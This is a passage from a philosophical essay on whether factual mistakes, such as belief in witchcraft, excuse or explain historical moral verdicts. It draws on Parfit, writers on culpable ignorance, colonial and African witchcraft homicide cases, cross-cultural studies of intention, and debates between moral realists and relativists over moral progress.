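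This is evidence of a causal effect, but it isn't clear that a factual belief changed the moral verdict. The writing exercise may have made people sympathise with the banker without teaching them anything about her. The researchers also measured vulnerability partly by asking how vulnerable someone was to "mistreatment", and calling something mistreatment is already a moral judgment. Someone who thinks that thieves deserve prison may rate them as less vulnerable to mistreatment because she doesn't count prison as mistreatment. In that case, her moral view would have influenced her vulnerability rating, which was supposed to explain her moral view.

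Not every attempt to vary people's assumptions has changed their judgments. Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, described a government violating a minority's rights and varied whether the country was the United States, Iran or an invented one. Neither liberals' nor conservatives' judgments differed significantly between countries. This supports Haidt only weakly, since readers may have made much the same assumptions about the government's actions in each case.

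Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) tested whether moral views influence factual beliefs. In one experiment, people read an essay arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about its benefits or drawbacks, yet readers changed their beliefs about both to fit the moral argument. This could explain why Ellsworth and Ross's respondents endorsed every reason on their own side, and why supporters of the death penalty tend to think it is cheap.

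A factual belief may help to produce a verdict, and the verdict may then make people readier to accept other beliefs that support it. So we cannot conclude that different factual beliefs explain people's different verdicts just because the two occur together. The experiments on the causes of sexual orientation illustrate the risk of making that inference.

### From living subjects to dead judges

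These experiments can't show what moved a particular judge in 1610. Many participants were students or people who answered questions online, sometimes for less than a dollar. They usually had a few minutes to read something, and no one's life depended on their answers. A judge in a witchcraft case had to send people to their deaths or release them, and he might have to defend his reasons to colleagues. His belief in witches was also part of a wider religious view, so a short correction would probably have moved him less than it moves a modern reader. If he did give up the belief, the effect might have been much greater.

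Whether correcting a belief changes the verdict also depends on what the belief is about. The belief that the death penalty deters crime is about what the punishment achieves, and many supporters can favor the penalty without it. The belief that a woman killed a child by magic is the accusation itself. Smyth's doubts about deterrence therefore do not apply to the witch trials, because people who want retribution can still change their minds when they learn that a prisoner is innocent. The old claims that homosexuality weakened men or emptied countries are more like the belief in deterrence, because they concerned the effects of an act and not whether the accused had committed it.

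When we read historical documents, we should ask whether a stated reason was convenient for the person who gave it. A supporter of the death penalty loses nothing by saying that it deters. Arran's concession to the Lords about seduction is better evidence, because he was campaigning for reform and had no obvious motive to invent a condition under which his own side would lose.

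## Can a mistake of fact make an appalling act right?

Explaining the witch executions by a factual error may seem to defend them. If the judges shared our principles and were wrong only about the facts, they may seem to have done nothing morally wrong. This argument has four steps.

(1) People act rightly if their act would be right were their factual beliefs true.

(2) The judges believed that the accused had killed by magic.

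(3) If the accused had killed by magic, it would have been right to execute them.

(4) So the judges acted rightly.

A similar argument applies to cases other than witchcraft. During the Black Death, people in Strasbourg and other towns burned Jews whom they accused of poisoning the wells, and the argument would clear anyone who sincerely believed the accusation. Most of us reject conclusions like (4), so something must be wrong with a premise or with the word "rightly".

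### Three senses of "right"

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished different senses in which we call acts right or wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the facts were as the available evidence suggests, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing they were as the agent believes. A judge who hangs a woman for killing a child by magic has done something terribly wrong in the fact-relative sense, because nobody can kill by magic, but he may have acted rightly in the belief-relative sense. Whether he acted wrongly in the evidence-relative sense depends on what he heard in court and what else he could have found out.

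When we ask what a doctor or a judge ought to decide, we usually mean what they ought to decide on the evidence they have, so the facts are not all that counts. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in 1991 that shows this. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000. Giving A has an expected value of 8. Giving either of the others has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000), or −495. Jill should obviously give A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do him more good.

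An act is right in the belief-relative sense if it would have been right had the agent's beliefs been true. Suppose Jill dreams that drug B will cure her patient, believes the dream and gives him B, which kills him. If her belief had been true, B would have been the best drug to give. So she acted rightly in this sense, but that is no defence of what she did.

Premise (1) is true by definition if "rightly" has its belief-relative sense. But (4) then means only that the judges did what would have been right if their beliefs had been true, which can be so even if every hanging was a grave injustice. If "rightly" has its fact-relative sense, (4) is alarming but (1) is false. A man who gives his guest poison, thinking it is medicine, still acts wrongly in this sense.

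The evidence-relative sense is harder to deal with. Michael Zimmerman, among others, argues that what we ought to do depends on our evidence, since nobody can be guided by facts they have no way of knowing. If a modern judge sends an innocent man to prison because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, many people would say that the judge did what he should have done, although the result was unjust. We might have to say the same about a seventeenth-century judge who had equally good evidence of witchcraft. The problem therefore remains for any judge whose evidence was good, though most of what we know about the trials suggests that such judges were rare.

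We could also ask whether the judge had a justification or only an excuse. Suppose the condemned woman's brother breaks into the jail and frees her. If the hanging would have been justified, the brother seems to be obstructing a rightful act, but if the judge only has an excuse, the brother is rescuing an innocent person. Most of us would side with the brother, but that doesn't quite settle the matter. He may know that she was at home when the child fell ill, and someone who ties rightness to evidence can say that both men acted rightly on what they knew. Criminal lawyers face the same problem over self-defence. Ghanayim (2007) explains that real self-defence removes the wrongfulness of the conduct, and treats wrongly believing that one is under attack as a mistake of fact.

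### When ignorance is the judge's own fault

Premise (2) is true of many judges, but a sincere belief can be the believer's own fault. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knew the ship was old and had often needed repairs. He had begun to doubt that it was seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He talked himself out of his doubts by reflecting that the ship had come home safely many times and that Providence would protect the families on board. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because, although his belief was sincere, he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had reached port.

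In a 1994 article, Michele Moody-Adams describes a related fault she calls affected ignorance, which is choosing not to know what one can and should know. An example is an official who demands confessions but would rather not hear how his interrogators get them. Moody-Adams was arguing against philosophers who excuse people in the past on the grounds that their culture made them unable to see that a practice was wrong. She says that cultures last only because people keep them going, and that some of those people may be avoiding awkward questions.

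Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think that ignorance excuses far more often than this. Suppose a judge hangs an innocent woman because he believes she is a witch. He is to blame for hanging her only if he is to blame for his belief, and he is to blame for his belief only if it came from some earlier fault, such as refusing to read a book that would have corrected him. But if he saw nothing wrong in leaving the book unread, he acted in ignorance then too, and we have to ask whether he was to blame for *that* ignorance. We can stop only when we reach something he did knowing it was wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame much less often than we suppose. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame, because it is so hard to tell whether a person knew at the time that he was doing wrong.

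Rosen's view has the odd consequence that a judge who feels he ought to check a confession, but is too lazy to do it, may be to blame for what follows, while a more arrogant judge who never suspects he could be wrong has an excuse. William FitzPatrick (2008) replies that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or dogmatism, even if they did not recognise these faults at the time, provided that we could reasonably have expected them to do better in their circumstances. Rosen can answer that it is unfair to expect someone to look for a mistake he saw no reason to suspect. They disagree about how much we may demand of people, and further facts about the judge would not settle that.

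An English judge in 1600 could have read Reginald Scot's attack on witch beliefs, but he could also have read Bodin, or *Daemonologie* (1597) by James VI of Scotland, which attacked Scot by name. He knew that the Bible commanded the death of witches and that most learned men believed witches existed. Most of us believe in viruses on similar grounds, because people who seem to know about them say they exist. It would be harsh to blame him merely for siding with the majority.

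A German judge who read Friedrich Spee in the 1630s had less excuse. Spee, who believed in witches himself, asked him only to look at what was happening in his own court, where almost anything a prisoner did could count against her. The court took fear as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as typical of a witch. A judge could check this without any science by asking what an innocent woman could have done to be released. He might be blameless for believing in witches but still be to blame for believing that this particular woman was one, which was the belief that led to her death.

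### If sex really did cause earthquakes

Premise (3) seems plausible for witches partly because the imaginary witch is a murderer. People who mean no harm are a better test of how much difference a factual belief can make on its own. Suppose that sex between men really did cause earthquakes, as Justinian may have feared.

The link might be a physical one that seismologists could measure. Two men who knew nothing about it would have done nothing to deserve punishment. They would be like Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill and infected the families she worked for. New York kept her in isolation for about 26 years in all. People still argue about whether the city treated her fairly, but the danger to others might justify isolating someone like her, however blameless she was. That justification also limits what the authorities may do. They should use the mildest measure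 that works, and they owe something to the person subjected to it. If separating the two men, or moving them away from the fault line, would protect the city, there is no case for burning them.

If the men knew that their having sex caused earthquakes and carried on, they might deserve punishment for knowingly risking thousands of lives. A husband and wife who knowingly caused earthquakes in the same way would deserve it equally. So even this supposition doesn't give Justinian the reason he wanted for condemning sex between men in particular.

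Justinian thought that God sent the earthquakes. If he was right, God decides to destroy the city, not the two men. Suppose a terrorist threatens to blow up a building unless the police shoot an innocent man. The two men are in a similar position to that man. Some utilitarians would say that the police should shoot him if there is really no other way to save the people inside, and many other people think they may not, but neither group would say that he deserves to be shot.

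Justinian could object that God is not a terrorist, because God is just and would never be angry about innocent conduct. But then the earthquakes are only evidence that the conduct is wrong, and the wrongness itself has to justify the penalty.

Believing that forbidden sex endangers everyone evidently does not commit a society to executing the people who have it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who expect incest to bring catastrophe and make innocent people suffer, even if the couple do not know that they are related. The whole community is responsible for repairing the damage. According to Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, the feared disasters include failed crops, miscarriages and the deaths of children, and the repair is a costly ritual. People also care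 whether the couple knew what they were doing, but Astuti and Bloch argue that they treat this as a separate matter from the catastrophe.

Almost any principle has terrible results when combined with a terrible enough supposition. "Protect people from murderers" would justify killing anyone we falsely believed was about to commit a massacre. So the fact that a principle could justify killing two men for having sex doesn't by itself show that the principle is bad.

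A better complaint is that a principle may give the wrong answer even in the imagined world. "Whoever brings disaster on the city deserves to die" does so, because it implies that a typhoid carrier deserves to die as well as a poisoner. Another is that a principle may give the right answer there but still be a bad one for people who make mistakes. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, argued that we should choose the rules we live by to suit the world as it is, not fantastic cases. Officials who may kill whenever they think the city is in danger will sometimes be wrong, and they will kill people whose neighbours already fear or dislike them. A better principle would require strong proof and forbid killing where something milder would do. A judge whose principle lacked these safeguards made a moral mistake as well as a factual one.

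### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morality

A judge might be wrong about morality as well as about magic. He might know exactly how much burning hurts and think the woman deserves it. Many philosophers would excuse his mistake about magic more readily than his moral one. One explanation, defended by Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman, is that we blame people for caring too little about what matters. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone mislabelled the bottle may care about him as much as anyone could. Another nurse knows the drug will hurt him but sincerely believes that his pain is unimportant. Her sincerity does not excuse her, since believing this is one way of not caring about him. In "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011), Harman concludes that moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing.

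Rosen and Zimmerman deny that factual mistakes are better excuses than moral ones. Rosen's example is an ancient Hittite lord who buys and sells slaves. Everyone he knows takes slavery for granted, and it has never occurred to him that it might be wrong. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him for failing to question what he had no reason to question, whether his mistake was moral or factual. A critic can reply that the lord did have a reason, because he could see that his slaves were suffering. Rosen would say that the lord could see their suffering without seeing that he had no right to cause it, and that only an exceptional person would draw that inference in a society where nobody else does.

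The answer affects how far a factual mistake can excuse a judge who convicted a woman of witchcraft. If Harman is right, a blameless belief in witchcraft might excuse the conviction but not his indifference to how she died. If Rosen is right, he could be blameless for both.

### Killers who believed in spirits and witches

Modern courts have had to judge people who killed because they believed in witches or spirits. Many criminal codes contain a rule like (1), with the added condition that the mistaken belief be reasonable. In the East African version, quoted in Kato's *Functional Psychosis and Witchcraft Fears*, someone who acts on "an honest and reasonable but mistaken belief" about the facts is no more responsible than if the belief had been true. The rule limits what a court may hold him responsible for, without implying that he acted rightly. To apply it, a court has to decide who counts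 as a reasonable person.

It also matters what the killer thought he was killing. *Conflict Between State Legal Norms and Norms Underlying Popular Beliefs* (Diwan, 2004) quotes a summary of Sudanese decisions from the 1930s, in which courts acquitted people who had killed a human being they believed was a ghost, but convicted of murder those who had killed a supposed witch. The summary calls this strange, but the killers' intentions differed. A man who attacks a supposed witch means to kill a person and thinks he has a good reason, while a man who attacks what he takes to be a ghost doesn't mean to kill a person at all.

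In *Regina v. Machekequonabe* (Ontario Divisional Court, 1897), the prisoner thought he was shooting at a wendigo, an evil spirit in human form that ate people. His community believed one was near their camp and had posted armed sentries in pairs. He saw a tall figure running in the distance, chased it, challenged it three times and fired when it did not answer. He had killed his father (his foster father, by some accounts). The jury accepted that he believed the figure was a wendigo that a bullet could kill, and that he was otherwise sane. But the trial judge told them the law recognised no justification for the killing, so they convicted him of manslaughter and recommended mercy.

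His lawyer argued on appeal that he had never intended to harm a human being, that his mistake was not unreasonable, and that the common law would excuse someone following a religious belief. Chief Justice Armour dismissed the appeal in two short paragraphs, saying only that there was evidence on which the jury could convict. He did not explain why the mistake was no defence, or whose standard of reasonableness he applied, so the case gives little support to any general principle.

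An earlier Canadian case is closer to the witch trials. In 1885 three Cree men executed an elderly woman they believed was a wendigo. According to *Heart of Ice* (2018), a court convicted them of murder, but they escaped the death penalty once the colonial authorities became convinced that the men's belief was genuine. Cree law allowed people to kill a wendigo, and one judge argued that the men therefore lacked the guilty mind that murder requires.

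In *Rex v Mbombela* (1933), the South African Appellate Division had to decide who the reasonable person is. Some children had looked through a chink in the door of a hut they thought was empty and seen two small feet. They called Mbombela, who was between 18 and 20. He decided the feet belonged to a tikoloshe, an evil spirit that looks like a little old man and dooms anyone who looks it in the face. He fetched a hatchet, went into the half-dark hut and struck the small figure several times. When he dragged the body outside, he found he had killed his nephew, a child of about nine.

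The trial judge accepted that Mbombela honestly believed he was attacking a spirit, but told the jury that the belief also had to be reasonable. They were to judge this by the standard of any reasonable person of Mbombela's age, not that of an ordinary 18-year-old living at home in a village like his. The jury convicted him of murder. The Appellate Division approved the single standard, which it described as that of "the man of ordinary intelligence, knowledge and prudence", but replaced the murder conviction with one for culpable homicide, a lesser crime that requires negligence rather than an intention to kill a person.

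*Attorney-General for Nyasaland v Jackson* (1957) made the standard more explicit. Kato reports that the federal court for what are now Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe treated belief in witchcraft as unreasonable by the standard of the man on the Clapham omnibus, the imaginary Londoner whom English lawyers use as their ordinary person. Kato calls this bad law and bad politics because it gave the people of Nyasaland no guidance except to become more like the English. Judges in Nigeria took a similar view in *Muhammedu Gadam*. The prisoner had clubbed a woman, saying that the blow would break the spell she had put on his wife. The wife died of an infection after a miscarriage. The judges accepted that people had honestly blamed witchcraft for her condition, but not that the belief was reasonable.

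These rulings may confuse a false belief with an unreasonable one. A villager whose parents, neighbours and healer all tell him that a curse made his wife ill has some evidence for this false belief, and he may have had no chance to learn about infections. But a court that accepted whatever a community believes would leave anyone the community suspects unprotected. An East African court warned in 1947 that doing so would give "a secure refuge for every scoundrel with homicidal tendencies". That is a reason to deter killers, but it does not show that any particular killer was careless about the truth.

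East African judges sometimes used a local standard when a killer pleaded provocation. They asked whether an ordinary member of his community would have believed that the victim was practising witchcraft in front of him. If so, and if the killer had acted in sudden anger, they could convict him of manslaughter instead of murder. Kato points out that most people who kill supposed witches act from fear, so the judges were stretching a rule about anger to cover fear.

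In *Rex vs Ndumiso Lawrence Shongwe* (2022), a case in the Supreme Court of Eswatini, the accused had found an older relative, Linah Shongwe, carrying plants from his cannabis field. She told him he would die before sunset, or at least before the marula season. He believed she had already killed his parents by witchcraft, and he beat her to death with a stick. The trial judge, Justice Mamba, convicted him of culpable homicide because she had provoked him, and sentenced him to ten years. But Mamba thought the precedents reflected Western ideas and ignored what people in Eswatini believe. He said a threat of death by witchcraft is no different from a raised knife to someone who believes in witchcraft. He asked the Supreme Court whether such a belief should sometimes be a complete defence.

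The Supreme Court of Eswatini said no, though a genuine belief could still reduce the sentence. It stressed that many defenceless people had died in such killings and that there were legal ways to settle disputes. It also noted that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. That requirement would count against the accused even if witchcraft were real. The prosecution had suggested that he could have told the family elders about the threat, and if a curse might take a month to work, he had time to do so. His factual beliefs alone would not have made the killing right, and (1) would not help him.

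Other courts no longer require a reasonable belief when the accused pleads self-defence. In *Beckford v The Queen* (1987), an appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council held that a person may use force that is reasonable in the circumstances as he honestly believes them to be. It added that a jury will seldom think a belief was honest if there were no grounds for it. A jury is more likely to think so when the whole village shares the belief. But South African judges kept the distinction between guilt and sentence. The Appellate Division's *S v Netshiavha* (1990) held that the reasonable man does not believe in witchcraft, but that someone who does may be less blameworthy and so deserve a lighter sentence. None of these courts held that a mistaken belief in witches or spirits made a killing right.

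Kato also describes a case in which the killers had acted as a court. In 1913, during an epidemic in Kenya, a council of Kikuyu elders found two men guilty of causing sixteen deaths by magic and had them burned in a hut. The colonial authorities charged 54 people with murder. The judge attributed the deaths to plague, meningitis and pneumonia, but accepted that the elders thought they had done "a meritorious act". By the standard of the man on the Clapham omnibus, the elders were unreasonable to believe what nearly everyone around them believed. So was every judge in England who hanged someone for witchcraft, although in 1600 most Londoners would have agreed with him.

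### Who accepts a mistake as an excuse?

Ordinary people also differ about whether a mistake of fact reduces blame. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. People heard stories about a man who hits someone. In one version, he thinks he is breaking up a fight between two people who are only playing. In others, he is defending himself, needs to reach a bucket to put out a fire, or has a history of mental illness. In another, he believes it is praiseworthy to hit weak people because it toughens them up, though his community disagrees. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished, and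 what others would think of him.

The mistake of fact made judgments much milder in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but made no difference in some places, such as Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Almost every society was more lenient about self-defence and the fire, but none was more lenient towards the man with unusual moral beliefs. This fits Harman's view that moral ignorance does not excuse, at least as a description of how people judge. But the man in the story had rejected his community's morality, whereas Rosen's Hittite lord and most witch judges had accepted theirs. People might have judged him differently if everyone around him had taught him to hit the weak.

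Barrett and colleagues also compared deliberate acts with accidental ones, and acts the person had a motive for with acts he had a motive to avoid. Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high for the more intentional version. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning a well and 1.5 times for breaking a food taboo, though the taboo result could have been due to chance. In Yasawa, and among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, intentions made little or no difference to judgments of some of the most harmful acts.

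Although Barrett led the earlier study, he and Saxe argue against the view that some cultures simply don't care what a wrongdoer was thinking. They point out that each society excused some acts and not others, and that the differences between stories were larger than that view predicts. The Malagasy villagers who expect disaster from unwitting incest will accept an apology and repayment from someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident. Americans often ignore intentions when someone breaks a speed limit, and their law holds the owner of a wild animal liable for the injuries it causes, however careful he was.

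Barrett and Saxe suggest that people may agree that reasonable mistakes excuse but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. Where water is scarce, people may feel that nobody should put anything into a shared well without being certain it is safe, and so they would blame a man who poisons it by mistake. Someone could blame the judge in a witch trial for the same reason. He may have been honest, and his belief in witches may have been as common as any in his time, but he should have made sure before doing something he could not undo.

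## What factual error implies for relativism and for moral progress

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the variety of moral codes across societies, periods and social classes to argue that there are no objective values. He called this the argument from relativity. Mackie admitted that this variety proves little by itself, since scientists also disagree and nobody infers that they have nothing to discover. But he thought scientists disagree because they are guessing at explanations from too little evidence, whereas people's moral views come from the way they already live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more likely than the idea that moral codes "express perceptions, most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted, of objective values".

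Mackie argued from the variety of moral views that ordinary moral claims are false, because the values they refer to do not exist. A relativist, unlike Mackie, concludes from the same variety that such claims can be true by the standards of some group. Both arguments are weaker if much of the variety comes from mistakes about the facts.

Mackie's explanation is also compatible with objective values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Monogamy might be the best arrangement even if people approve of it only because they grew up with it. To refute realism, Mackie needs a further premise, such as that people in favourable conditions would agree about moral truths if there were any. Realists could reply that we cannot know moral truths, but few want to. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, says that this would leave them with "a logically coherent position that contains about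 zero appeal". Realists prefer to argue that the people who disagreed were not in favourable conditions, often because they had the facts wrong.

Smyth collects statements of this view from several realists, some stronger than others. David Brink says only that many moral disagreements depend on disagreements about non-moral facts. Shafer-Landau thinks that a great deal of disagreement would disappear if people corrected their factual errors and their mistakes about how to achieve their aims. Richard Boyd believes that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all the moral disagreement that arises in ordinary life. The witch trials support Brink's claim. Boyd's is much harder to believe, because many Americans support the death penalty without thinking that it deters, and sixteen years after Parliament legalised homosexual acts, few people in Britain saw nothing wrong with them.

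Wedgwood makes this reply about Aristotle's defence of slavery. He thinks our disagreement with Aristotle gives us no reason to doubt our own view, because researchers have refuted Aristotle's belief that mental inferiority made non-Greeks better off as slaves. Smyth thinks Wedgwood has not shown that this belief produced Aristotle's verdict. Even if it did, if only a factual belief divides us from Aristotle, then we agree with him that people who really cannot look after themselves may be owned by people who can, and most of us do not. We think that an adult with a severe intellectual disability may need a guardian, but that the guardian must act for her benefit and may not sell her. Correcting Aristotle's mistake might have freed most slaves, but it would have left a moral disagreement about anyone who fitted his description.

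Mackie could also ask where the factual mistakes came from. A master who lives off other people's labour has a motive to think them inferior, and villagers who blame their neighbours whenever a cow dies may come to believe that many of them are witches. If a way of life produces both the factual belief and the verdict, Mackie's explanation and the realist's may both be true. The realist can still say that the belief was false, and that people who gave it up had better grounds for their new verdict.

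### Why should our side be the reliable one?

David Enoch, another realist, is struck by how easily he can explain moral disagreement. Moral questions are complicated, self-interest influences people's beliefs, and people manipulate one another. Smyth replies that the same explanations apply to realists. If self-interest and ideology explain why people in general have disagreed about slavery, a modern opponent of slavery has as much reason to doubt her own view as the slave-owner's, and she needs to explain why only he went wrong.

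Smyth's challenge starts from assumptions that he thinks most realists share.

(1) Moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes and are consistent with one another, and sincere, unbiased people in favourable conditions are very likely to find them.

(2) People in every society inquire sincerely into morality.

(3) Whole societies have rejected my core moral beliefs.

(4) My core moral beliefs are true.

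Smyth uses "core" for the beliefs that first attract people to realism, such as the belief that race and sex make no difference to a person's moral worth. Claims (3) and (4) imply that whole societies have been wrong about important matters, whereas (1) and (2) suggest that people who inquire should generally get such matters right. These claims are strictly compatible, because the sincerity described in (2) doesn't guarantee good conditions. But a realist who blames bad conditions must explain what was wrong with them and why her own are better. Otherwise her having the right beliefs looks like luck, and Smyth thinks that people should lose confidence in a belief once they see that it could be true only by luck.

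Factual error is useful to realists because it can show which side of a moral disagreement is mistaken. A judge in 1600 believed that a woman had killed a child by magic, and we have good evidence that nobody can. This explains his mistake without casting doubt on our own view. But realists mainly want to defend the equal worth of human beings, and Smyth thinks that the supposed factual mistakes about this are often either moral views presented as facts, as with the abbot who called Jews inhuman, or rationalisations produced afterwards.

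Some philosophers think that someone with strong evidence for a belief may keep it without explaining why equally capable people disagree. Smyth leaves this view aside, noting that realists have usually preferred to explain other people's errors. He does discuss the suggestion that anyone who reflected properly would come to oppose slavery. He replies that hardly anyone's opposition began that way, and that the realist herself learned hers from the society she grew up in. He compares her to someone who discovers that a red light is shining on an object. That person cannot keep trusting that the object is red just because people with good eyesight might also see it as red in normal light.

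Smyth has since offered realists a better answer, which Charlie Blunden describes in *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The World Values Survey has asked people in almost 100 countries about "emancipative" values, such as freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance of other people's ways of life. Support for these values has risen in nearly every country over forty years. Security, education and access to information predict this support better than a country's religion or location does. The same conditions help people learn mathematics and science, so Smyth argues that they probably help people learn about morality too.

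This argument assumes that moral knowledge grows in the same conditions as other knowledge, but not that emancipative values are correct. Blunden notes that someone might think we learn more about morality from being poor, or from living among a few people we know well. Education does not always improve factual beliefs either. Bodin was learned, and belief in witchcraft is more common among educated Malawians.

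### Relativists need factual error too

Relativists face a problem too, even though they do not claim that their society found a moral truth that others missed. If moral claims are true by the standards of the people who make them, then many appalling claims have been true. Smyth says that support for slavery was virtually universal before 1700, and that most relativists today do not want to say that all those people were right to think they could own others.

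Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street therefore exclude from people's standards any attitudes they hold only because they are mistaken about the facts. For example, a judge who burned a woman for killing a child by magic thought that murderers deserve to die and that innocent people do not. If we correct his belief about what she did, burning her was wrong by his own standards. A relativist can say this without appealing to any principle the judge rejected, and can say the same about a ruler who punished sex between men only because he thought it caused earthquakes.

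How much a relativist needs this correction depends on whose standards she thinks count. If the speaker's standards count, she can call slavery wrong without the correction, because it is wrong by her own standards, but she has to admit that a slave-owner who called it right spoke truly. An agent relativist, who judges people by the standards of their own society, needs the correction even to say that the slave-owner acted wrongly.

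The relativist may also find it hard to explain how she and the slave-owner disagree. If she means only that her standards forbid slavery, and he means only that his allow it, both may be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. She can say that they disagree in attitude, because she wants slavery to end and he wants it to continue. Or she can say that they are judging a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it, so nobody who applies one set of standards has to say that both are right.

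Smyth's doubts about factual explanations therefore count against relativists as well as realists. If a verdict did not come from a false belief, correcting the belief will not change the verdict, and the relativist must accept that the verdict is true by the standards of the people who hold it.

### When there was no mistake to correct

Suppose a Parisian approved of the execution of Damiens. He knew what Damiens had done and how much Damiens was suffering, did not expect the execution to deter anyone, and thought Damiens deserved it. This Parisian made no factual mistake for the relativist to correct.

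Harman and Street accept what follows from cases like this. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Harman argued that when we say someone ought not to have done something, we assume he shares the motives we are appealing to. He therefore thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, although we can still call Hitler evil. Street imagines a fully informed and perfectly consistent Caligula whose strongest wish is to torture people. She grants that he would have good reason to torture them, but thinks that nobody we meet is much like him and that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. Her reply is less reassuring about the Parisian, who may have been quite an ordinary man.

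Wong restricts which moralities can be true. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that people need morality to cooperate and to live worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits how they can do so. Many possible codes do not meet these requirements, but several do, so he remains a relativist. He also holds that people should be able to justify a morality to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A slave-owner's morality fails this test if he can defend slavery to his slaves only by telling them they are naturally inferior, even if he would go on defending it after learning the truth. Damiens's execution is harder for Wong to rule out, because a magistrate might have defended it to other Parisians without saying anything false. Realists can also object that justifying rules to the people who live under them is itself a moral requirement, which Wong applies to everyone.

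Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, notes that some people see moral progress as a challenge to relativism, and that the philosopher Jesse Prinz responds by appealing to non-moral standards. One moral code may be more consistent than another, fit the facts better, or do more for people's well-being. A relativist can therefore say that France improved by these standards when it stopped tearing prisoners apart. But someone who cares more about avenging the king than about anyone's well-being could accept the comparison and ask why it matters. The relativist can reply only that most people do care about well-being.

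A relativist could also treat progress as relative to a society. Blunden discusses this view alongside a 2020 Pew survey, in which 94 per cent of people in Sweden but only 7 per cent in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. On this view, growing acceptance would count as progress in Sweden but not in Nigeria. Blunden objects that cultures have no clear borders. He also asks why a gay Nigerian, who may face prison or a mob, should have to accept his neighbours' opinion on whether his freedom would be an improvement.

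Most people are not consistent relativists or realists. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014) asked 384 Americans to imagine a friend who disagreed with someone about slavery, women's suffrage or same-sex marriage. Participants rated their agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.84 when the other person lived in the present and 4.62 when she lived in a past society where most people shared her view. Agreement had a correlation of only 0.24 with belief in moral progress on particular issues. They also asked whether such moral claims are true or false or just opinions, and the answers correlated at 0.13 with belief in moral progress in general.

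Uttich and colleagues had expected a stronger connection between objectivism and belief in moral progress, but they note that a relativist can consistently believe in progress and an objectivist can consistently deny it. Participants were much more confident that there had been progress over slavery (5.54 out of 7) than that history tends towards a more perfect moral world (3.84).

### Is losing a false belief moral progress?

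Lewis said that there is no moral advance in not executing witches when we do not think they exist. He compared this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house. But traps in a house without mice catch nothing, whereas the courts were killing tens of thousands of people. Ending the executions was an improvement, whatever anyone believed, because fewer innocent people died in pain.

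In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer calls such a change moral progress in the wide sense. Buchanan and Powell prefer a narrow sense, which involves people's moral capacities. They are reluctant to count even the long decline in violence, because they think it came from institutions that gave people selfish reasons to behave better. Sauer would count both kinds of change. He argues that one rarely occurs without the other, since people usually reduce deaths partly because they think the deaths matter, and as deaths become rarer, people are less willing to accept those that remain. He adds that a narrow definition of progress implies a narrow definition of decline. We could not call climate change a moral decline, for example, because it is a side effect of ordinary activities such as driving to work.

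Sauer quotes Philip Kitcher, who says that societies make progress when they change in ways that improve their members' lives. Kitcher thinks it is easier to judge progress on a particular problem than the progress of a whole society. We can ask whether a country has become better at protecting innocent suspects without deciding whether it is better overall.

Lewis could grant all this and say that he was asking a different question, whether people had come to understand right and wrong better. The king who stops executing people only because he cannot afford his executioner has not gained any such understanding.

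But Lewis also overlooks how people lose a false belief. Salazar stopped trusting the confessions because he examined them. Someone who examines the evidence before condemning a stranger is more just than someone who does not, even if they have the same principles. Moody-Adams's account of moral progress supports this view. She thinks that people seldom discover new moral principles and more often come to understand better the values they already have. When they fail to do so, it is because they have little incentive to examine what their society does. Inquisitors who already believed that they must not punish the innocent made this kind of progress when they looked into how their own tribunal had obtained its confessions.

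Not everyone who gives up a false belief has improved in this way. Albersmeier reports a dispute over whether overcoming ignorance counts as moral progress when nobody was to blame for the ignorance. A blameless judge who happens to read a convincing book becomes better informed but may be no more careful than before. A gentleman who dismissed stories of witchcraft because poor old women told them had not become more careful either. Sauer makes a similar point about learning in general, that the abilities that make someone better at chess can also make a bigot's prejudices more sophisticated.

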